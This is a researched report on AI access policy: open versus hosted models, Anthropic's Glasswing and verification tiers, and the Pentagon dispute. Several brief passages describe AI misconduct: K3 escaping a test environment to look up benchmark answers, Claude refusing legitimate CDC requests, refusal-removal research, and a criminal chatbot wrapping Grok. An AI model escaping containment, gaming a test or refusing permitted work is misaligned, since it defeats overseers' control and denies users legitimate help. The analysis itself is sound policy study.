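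Open models are also often cheaper to run. One attempt at AISI's simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could try about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude.

### Recorded misuse

The most detailed accounts of misuse in 2025 and 2026 concern hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the work of attacking about 30 targets, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic knew this because the attackers had used its own service.

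The clearest comparable case with an open model is smaller. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for searching a victim's computer. The team linked the malware to Russian military hackers. Investigators could identify the model because the malware contacted it through Hugging Face's hosted service. If the hackers had run Qwen on their own server, investigators might have found only that server's address in the malware.

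Criminals seem willing to use both hosted and open models. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One was a disguised connection to Grok, xAI's hosted model, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open model from Mistral.

The worst misuse of open models has been to make sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed to make such images and work offline, where nobody could detect them. Running a model on a company's own servers did not prevent similar abuse in January 2026, when Grok's users produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. But xAI could restrict the feature once regulators objected, which is impossible with a model already on an offender's computer.

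The longer list of hacking cases for hosted models does not show that they are more dangerous, because their misuse may be easier to detect. If developers notice one in five misuses of hosted models and investigators trace one in a hundred misuses of downloaded ones, ten known cases of each would imply 50 real cases with hosted models and 1,000 with downloaded ones. The true detection rates are unknown, and the difference in real cases could be smaller, since attackers who want the strongest model have a reason to use a hosted one.

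The same problem affects the best evidence that open models are safe. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, and thought this weakened the case for a ban. If investigators traced one attack in a hundred to the model used, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no attribution even after fifty serious attacks. A sudden rise in break-ins would be visible whatever tool the attackers used, so Lambert's finding is evidence against an immediate disaster, but it is only weak evidence against a slow increase.

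### What defenders and researchers gained

Defenders often handle data that they cannot send to an outside company, such as records of a break-in at a hospital, but they can run an open model on their own machines. In 2025 the network company Cisco adapted a small Llama model for security work and published it so that others could run it themselves. AISI lists other advantages, including that no provider can change or withdraw the model once a team depends on it.

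The benefits to researchers are easier to document, because researchers publish what they find. The work of one AISI team depends partly on access to model weights. Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) and found that each model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depended on a single pattern in its internal calculations. The finding helped explain why safety training is so fragile. It also gave everyone a cheap way to stop models from refusing, and versions with the pattern deleted soon appeared online.

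The benefits reach well beyond security. Mozilla describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a model offline on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava. Because none of these models could help anyone carry out a cyberattack, the examples support openness for modest models more than for the weights of a frontier model.

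There is little evidence that open models have either caused or prevented attacks. When a company repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to report, and no one has counted how many of these repairs depended on an open model.

### Openness as a check on a few firms

Many supporters of open models care less about hacking than about who will control the technology. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues explain how open models could spread power. Users can change how an open model behaves, whereas only the developer of a closed model decides what it will do. Competitors can build on open weights without paying to train a model themselves, and a society that uses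 many modified models is less exposed to a flaw in one of them.

However, publishing a model's weights doesn't give everyone the means to run it. K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so running the model takes a server full of specialised chips. Most people would have to rent access from a company that owns one, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that openness will reduce the power of the few firms that supply chips and computing. More people can run smaller models, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a home computer's graphics card match frontier models within a year.

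The main reply is that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Constantin notes that in August, K3 escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The developer of a hosted model could have withdrawn or changed it for every user that day. Moonshot could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it, and an attacker would have no reason to.

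A developer unsure whether to publish a model has a reason to wait, because it can publish the model later but cannot take it back once published. Waiting could also do harm if a few firms or a government gain an irreversible lead in the meantime. Open models are currently only a few months behind closed ones, which is probably close enough to prevent such a lead unless AI greatly speeds up its own development.

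## What happened when AI models were restricted to vetted organisations

A developer can let other people use a model without releasing its weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that this gives far more control than publishing only some of the model's files, because people who have only some of the files either cannot use the model at all or can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They left out the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

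Structured access avoids this problem because users never hold a copy of the model. The developer decides who may use it, for what, and how often, and must also stop users from retraining it to remove those limits or copying it through distillation. If a use turns out to be harmful, the developer can change the rules for everyone at once.

### How a trusted-access programme works

A trusted-access programme relaxes these controls for users the developer has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the steps for security professionals who want fewer refusals from Claude.

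1. Anthropic checks who is applying. Individuals show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number.
2. Applicants describe their work. A firm that stages break-ins for a living must also offer evidence, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.
3. Applicants accept the terms. Approval covers work on their own systems, and they need separate permission to serve customers. The terms forbid extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data at every level.
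4. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards to suit the work. An analyst who studies malware gets fewer refusals on that task, but not the permissions of a team that simulates attacks.
5. Anthropic keeps records of what users do so that it can look for misuse, although some customers have an exemption.
6. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation.

Identity is much easier to check than intent, because a professional tester differs from a thief in having the consent of the target's owner. Anthropic asks testing teams inside companies and governments to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It also asks organisations to attest that they have the required security measures, and in both cases it relies partly on the applicant's word.

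An approved user can also share a login or have it stolen. Where Anthropic allows access keys, it therefore requires them to expire within seven days, and it caps the number of users in its less restricted tiers. Expiry limits how long a stolen key works, but neither rule stops an approved employee from running requests for an outsider. The anthrax investigation is also a reminder that a trusted insider may be the attacker.

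### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

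Claude Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, cites a test in which Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had not trained the model for security work. The skill came from general training in coding and reasoning, so a developer could not easily avoid it while still building a model that programs well.

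Anthropic instead gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which support the often unpaid maintainers of free software.

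On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. They included operators of power, water, health and communications systems. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

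### The unauthorised users

A small group of outsiders in a private online forum was using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and an unnamed source. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment. The group still had access two weeks later but had reportedly not used the model for hacking, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026).

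David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably been able to use the model. He thought a leak was bound to happen and that every new partner made one more likely. The formula for the chance of at least one misuse among many holders supports him. If 50 organisations each gave the model to 100 employees, and each employee independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39 per cent. With 200 organisations, it would be 86 per cent.

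If those 200 organisations could each admit only 25 people, the chance would fall back to 39 per cent. Limiting users within each organisation can therefore offset a fourfold increase in partners. Anthropic now sets a 25-person limit in its least restricted tier and is moving Glasswing's members to that tier.

Such a limit might not have prevented the April leak, because the outsiders came in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. A developer that vets its partners also has to vet everyone who helps it run the model. But the leak did less lasting damage than the 2023 LLaMA leak, in which the model's weights were leaked. Anthropic still held the weights of Mythos Preview, so it could cut off the intruders' access once it had identified them.

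### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first progress report in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). That total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check the total or count how many of the flaws the partners have repaired.

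Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's own search of open-source software, because the company publishes a running tally. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) examined the figures for 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Findings Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers had patched | 629 |

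About one reported flaw in eight had a patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure, 217 fixes, because it counts only entries that Anthropic's public list marks as fixed. KIberblick prefers 629, which includes patches by maintainers who never answered Anthropic's report. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data about software flaws, but even the higher figure is small.

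People cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the models find them. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The service lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the work from Anthropic to them.

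The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic counted 94.2 per cent of the checked findings as real, but only 17 per cent of all findings had been checked, and the count includes duplicates. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities. He confirmed six, all of low severity. These results come from one project, so they don't establish how good the other reports are, but they illustrate how much work false alarms can create for a maintainer.

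Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A company can assign engineers to the job, whereas an open-source project may have to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough (Anthropic, *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, 2026).

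### One model, two versions

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. By the end of that month it was offering a newer model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users, and the US government had temporarily frozen both. In a later release, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), safeguards on the public version block most security work, and fewer safeguards apply to vetted users.

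The pairing gives everyone the model's help with ordinary tasks, but the public now relies on filters instead of restricted access for protection. An outsider in April had to get access to Mythos Preview, whereas anyone can now use Fable and an attacker has to get past its filters. Anthropic's own researchers found that simple techniques for getting past filters failed on Claude models. The filters also block some legitimate programmers, and Anthropic is still trying to reduce these errors.

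OpenAI took this approach from the start. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in April and two weeks later described its programme for defenders in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). In one example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploits a published flaw, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the code and tested it on a practice server. That version refused to attack a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the least restricted version, agreed to. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be better at hacking.

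| User | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Safeguards block most security work | Standard safeguards |
| Vetted defender | Defense Access, open to individuals | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Team that simulates attacks | Red Team Access, up to 75 people | GPT-5.5-Cyber, at first only for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Team that tests power grids or payments between banks | Specialized Access, up to 25 people, vetted with the US government | No separate level |

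OpenAI accepts that it will need to know more about which systems users are targeting, and whether they have permission, before it can widen access.

### Access for biologists

Anthropic's programme relaxes only its safeguards on hacking and keeps those on biology in force in every tier. OpenAI's August 2025 documentation for GPT-5 described a special-access programme that would give vetted customers a less restricted model for life-science research, but there seems to be no public tally of its results comparable to Glasswing's.

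In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) found little guidance on how to give verified researchers controlled access. They propose sorting biological questions into three groups. Models would refuse almost everyone who asked how to obtain a live, dangerous pathogen, discuss general methods of engineering viruses with verified scientists, and answer harmless questions from anyone. They also wrote 542 test questions so that developers can check whether a model refuses too little or too much.

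Another proposal would restrict some of the data used to train biological models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts such data into five levels and would keep most of it open. The highest level covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

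Researchers would use the most hazardous data inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to isolated computers that hold the data, and could take away only results that someone had checked. They could not take the weights of a model trained on that data. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way, and both sides of the H5N1 dispute wanted something like this in 2012.

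Bloomfield and colleagues would also log who used the data and use software to look for unusual behaviour, such as a surge in downloads the week before someone leaves a job. Without a good record of normal behaviour, such software would raise many false alarms. The scheme covers newly created data, so it could not withdraw what scientists have already published. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that models need laboratory results to predict how dangerous a virus is. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if those predictions are good enough, the scheme's levels will need revising.

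### Who chooses the defenders

Under Glasswing, Anthropic chose which defenders got access, and it sells AI to many of them. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and a competing bank could reasonably ask why it had to wait. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model does not necessarily spread power either, just as letting everyone buy handcuffs would still leave arrests to the police. The second reply is a fair criticism of openness, but it doesn't justify letting a company choose who gets access. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would give that choice to regulators or national AI safety institutes. Only identified users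 could use capable models, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, while anyone could download models built for learning. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over work like Glasswing's.

In October Anthropic began vetting members of its top tier together with the US government. That adds a check on the company but also gives one country influence over who may test power grids elsewhere. Foreign organisations have already had to wait for access. According to a post on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), only some vetted US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 until October.

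Smaller defenders were left out too. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing's 200 or so members are at most about one in a thousand of them. The main counterargument is that a fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it. Willison, an independent developer without access, called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off". Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals and aims to decide on applications within two days. It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

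Other critics doubted the danger itself. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared it to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. VulnCheck pointed out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, though a successful programme would also produce a low number.

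There is better evidence on the model's ability, which was real, though the announcement was probably also good publicity. Mozilla did make the 271 repairs, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. OpenAI also restricted its own least guarded hacking model within weeks of Altman's remark.

### How soon rivals caught up

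On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began in December 2026 and runs to June 2027, but some rivals had models that capable before it began.

OpenAI had arguably caught up before Anthropic made the forecast. The Decoder reported in May, a month after Glasswing began, that GPT-5.5-Cyber performed roughly as well as Mythos on tests of cyberattack skills. In August, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building working exploits, and its safeguards were weak, as Anthropic had feared.

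The match was less complete on Epoch AI's broader hacking index, where GLM-5.3's lag would put it level with models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Two companies also fall short of the "many" in the forecast. The forecast was too slow for the nearest rival and for one important skill, but it may still prove about right for the industry as a whole.

Glasswing's partners therefore had about four months, from April to August, before anyone could download a model that was similarly good at building exploits. They kept some advantage after that because Anthropic gave vetted users newer versions of Mythos. Open-source maintainers needed much longer than four months. They patched 629 of the reported flaws in roughly seven months, or about 90 a month. At that rate the other 4,458 would take more than four years, although some will turn out not to be flaws and AI may speed up the repairs.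 Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days, instead of the usual 90, to repair a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw.

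## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

A company that breaks the rules of a trusted-access programme can lose its access. Anthropic also tried to hold the US military to rules, through usage restrictions, which are contract or policy terms that forbid certain uses of a model. The resulting dispute tested whether a supplier can hold a government to such terms, and raised the harder question of whether it should.

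### The contract and its two exceptions

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with both restrictions in place.

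That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services.

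Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

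Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal.

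### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered the designation under the older law, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She suspended all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review the designation under the second law, passed in 2018. In April it declined to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

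| Question | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | "An adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Was Anthropic one? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
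| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |

The courts could disagree about who counts as a risk because Congress worded the two laws differently, but their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, which complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so himself while he was still negotiating. Madison wanted officials in separate positions to check one another to prevent this kind of conflict.

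The D.C. Circuit's majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same dates. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and had won the 2025 contract anyway. The Pentagon acted only when talks broke down. The dates cannot settle the question, because Amodei refused the term and criticised it in the same public statement.

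The majority also read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a supplier that openly trains limits into its product. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce suppliers.

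Lin's ruling was narrow. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and she called it "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could also end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she did not need to decide whether the two exceptions were good policy.

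Michael nevertheless announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). He was right about the designation under the 2018 law, which Lin had no power to review. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

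Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not return as a customer. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

### Restrictions the supplier cannot enforce

At a hearing in March, Anthropic's lawyer told Lin that the company cannot see how the military uses a deployed model, change how it works or turn it off, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a contractor and has no role in running it after that. Software on the military version gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. The arrangement therefore lacks the logs and the ability to withdraw access that define structured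 access.

Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a news report or a contractor. It has little chance of discovering one if it may lose contracts for asking how its product is used. In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in the court record described Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's role in the raid, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason to fear that the company might disable its software.

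Training is more effective, because a model that has learned to refuse a task keeps refusing after it is delivered. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as evidence that the military could not depend on Claude. Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but the judges reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions and that Anthropic would shape each one.

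The Pentagon tests new versions of Claude before using them, but its lawyers said AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. Tests can indeed miss a hidden loyalty. But the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models of its kind, so the same worry applies to Claude's replacements.

A written restriction works only if the customer intends to follow it. Suppliers can avoid relying on the customer's goodwill by training the restriction into the model, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, doing so can make them a national security risk.

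### The terms other developers accepted

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company claimed to have secured the same protections Anthropic wanted, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026). Many people doubted this, and OpenAI's head of hardware resigned in protest.

The extracts OpenAI published from its agreement allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, except to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can loosen this exception by rewriting its policy, whereas Anthropic's would have applied regardless of department policy. OpenAI later added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans.

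OpenAI may be better placed to enforce the terms it did obtain. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to OpenAI. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the full contract and how the safeguards work on classified networks.

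Other developers reportedly accepted less control over how their models are used. Axios reported in February that xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models in classified work. The Information later reported that Google's classified agreement advises against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions.

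Competition among suppliers makes it hard for any one of them to restrict how the government uses AI. If each of five suppliers independently had a 60 per cent chance of refusing some use, the chance that all five would refuse is only about 8 per cent. The most willing supplier therefore determines whether the use goes ahead, as in the unilateralist's curse. The Pentagon could also turn to open-weight models. Similarly, when drug companies tried to keep their products out of American executions, several states found other suppliers or methods.

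### The Iran war and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. According to Fox News, the US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and maintains that humans made the final decisions. The Pentagon still had access to Claude during the phase-out.

Most of what is known about particular strikes comes from the press. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. US officials quoted in press accounts blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that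 its software was at fault.

Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. No one has therefore established that Claude, or any other AI system, caused the error. Officials may find it convenient to blame software for an old map, and a supplier to point to the human who approved the target.

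Even if Claude did help to select the school, the strike would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, which forbade killing without a human decision. But human approval offers little protection if the reviewer doesn't have time to check the target. At a thousand targets in 24 hours, ten teams working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each one, which may be too short to discover that a building on an old list has become a school. A rule requiring enough time and evidence for each review might have protected the children better than a ban on full autonomy.

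### Wider access under NSPM-11

The government's demand for frontier models kept growing during the lawsuits. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), three days after an executive order on reviewing new models before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NSPM-11 directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also directs several agencies to help companies secure their data centres.

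NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and operate within "applicable laws, government policies, and guidance". Congress writes the laws, but the executive branch writes most of the policies and guidance, so it can loosen many of its own limits. Wider access also lets many more people use powerful models. Some of them may notice and report abuse, but they all answer to the same president, which limits the protection their numbers add.

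Officials were also discussing Mythos with Anthropic, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun using it. She took this as evidence that the government did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. Agencies may instead have disagreed with one another, or wanted the model badly enough to accept the risk.

### Who should decide on lawful force

The first argument for the government is accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a war's funding, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to letting a vendor the military depends on reserve control over lawful operations.

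Practical difficulties support his position. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception, but an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a company's answer. If every supplier set its own rules, commanders would also have to remember what each one allowed. Letting every supplier refuse would give a few executives a veto over national defence, which would itself concentrate power. An owner could use that veto to stop the military from defending an ally he disliked.

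The argument for Anthropic is that "lawful" can permit a great deal when technology has moved faster than legislation. US agencies have bought Americans' phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could never study all of it, but AI could combine such records into a file on almost everyone. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, asked to support Anthropic in court on the surveillance issue. Pentagon policy likewise does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

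Governments also interpret the law for themselves, sometimes in secret. The NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, and officials regarded the programme as lawful, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier that agrees to every lawful use is in practice agreeing to whatever government lawyers approve until a court overrules them.

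The government can buy elsewhere if a supplier refuses to sell, so a refusal is not a veto. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's engineers may also know better than military officers how the model fails. When AI replaces soldiers and clerks who might have disobeyed orders, a supplier's refusal could partly take the place of theirs. Nearly forty employees of OpenAI and Google thought the danger serious enough to support Anthropic, a competitor, in court.

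Both arguments are strong, but they concern different questions. The case for elected government justifies the Pentagon in rejecting Anthropic's terms and ending the contract, but not in trying to cut the company off from every military contractor, which threatened customers who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic's right to refuse does not show that its two exceptions were the right ones, or that it alone should decide when they apply.

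Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, warn against assuming that either side serves the public. They think the military can reasonably demand products that meet its needs, but they object to the punishment of Anthropic. They call Anthropic's stance admirable but "primarily posturing", since a reputation for ethics could be worth more to the company than the lost contracts. Anthropic gave up a large contract to keep a rule, which is some evidence of integrity, though weaker if the company expected to profit from refusing.

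They propose new laws on military AI and stronger protection for companies that sell to the government. If Congress wrote the two exceptions into law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Congressional committees and inspectors general could also examine classified uses that no supplier can see. But a president can veto such a bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Until Congress acts, the officials who want to use the models and the companies that want to sell them will largely decide the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

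## Governments deciding who may use a model or learn a finding

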